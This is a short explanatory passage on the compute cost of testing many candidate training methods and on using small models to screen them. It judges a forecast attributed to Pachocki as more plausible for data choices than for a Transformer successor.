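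A new training method has to be tested in training runs, and testing a thousand candidates at 1,152 GPU-hours each, as in the comparison of sorted and shuffled texts, takes 1.15 million GPU-hours. Unlike a correct proof, which stays correct, a training method that does better than others at one size may do worse at another.

Researchers can use predictors and small models to eliminate many of the thousand candidates before starting a large run. Pachocki's forecast is therefore most plausible for changes that researchers can rank reliably with small models, such as choices of training data. It is less plausible for a successor to the Transformer, because the new architecture's advantage might hardly show in small experiments.
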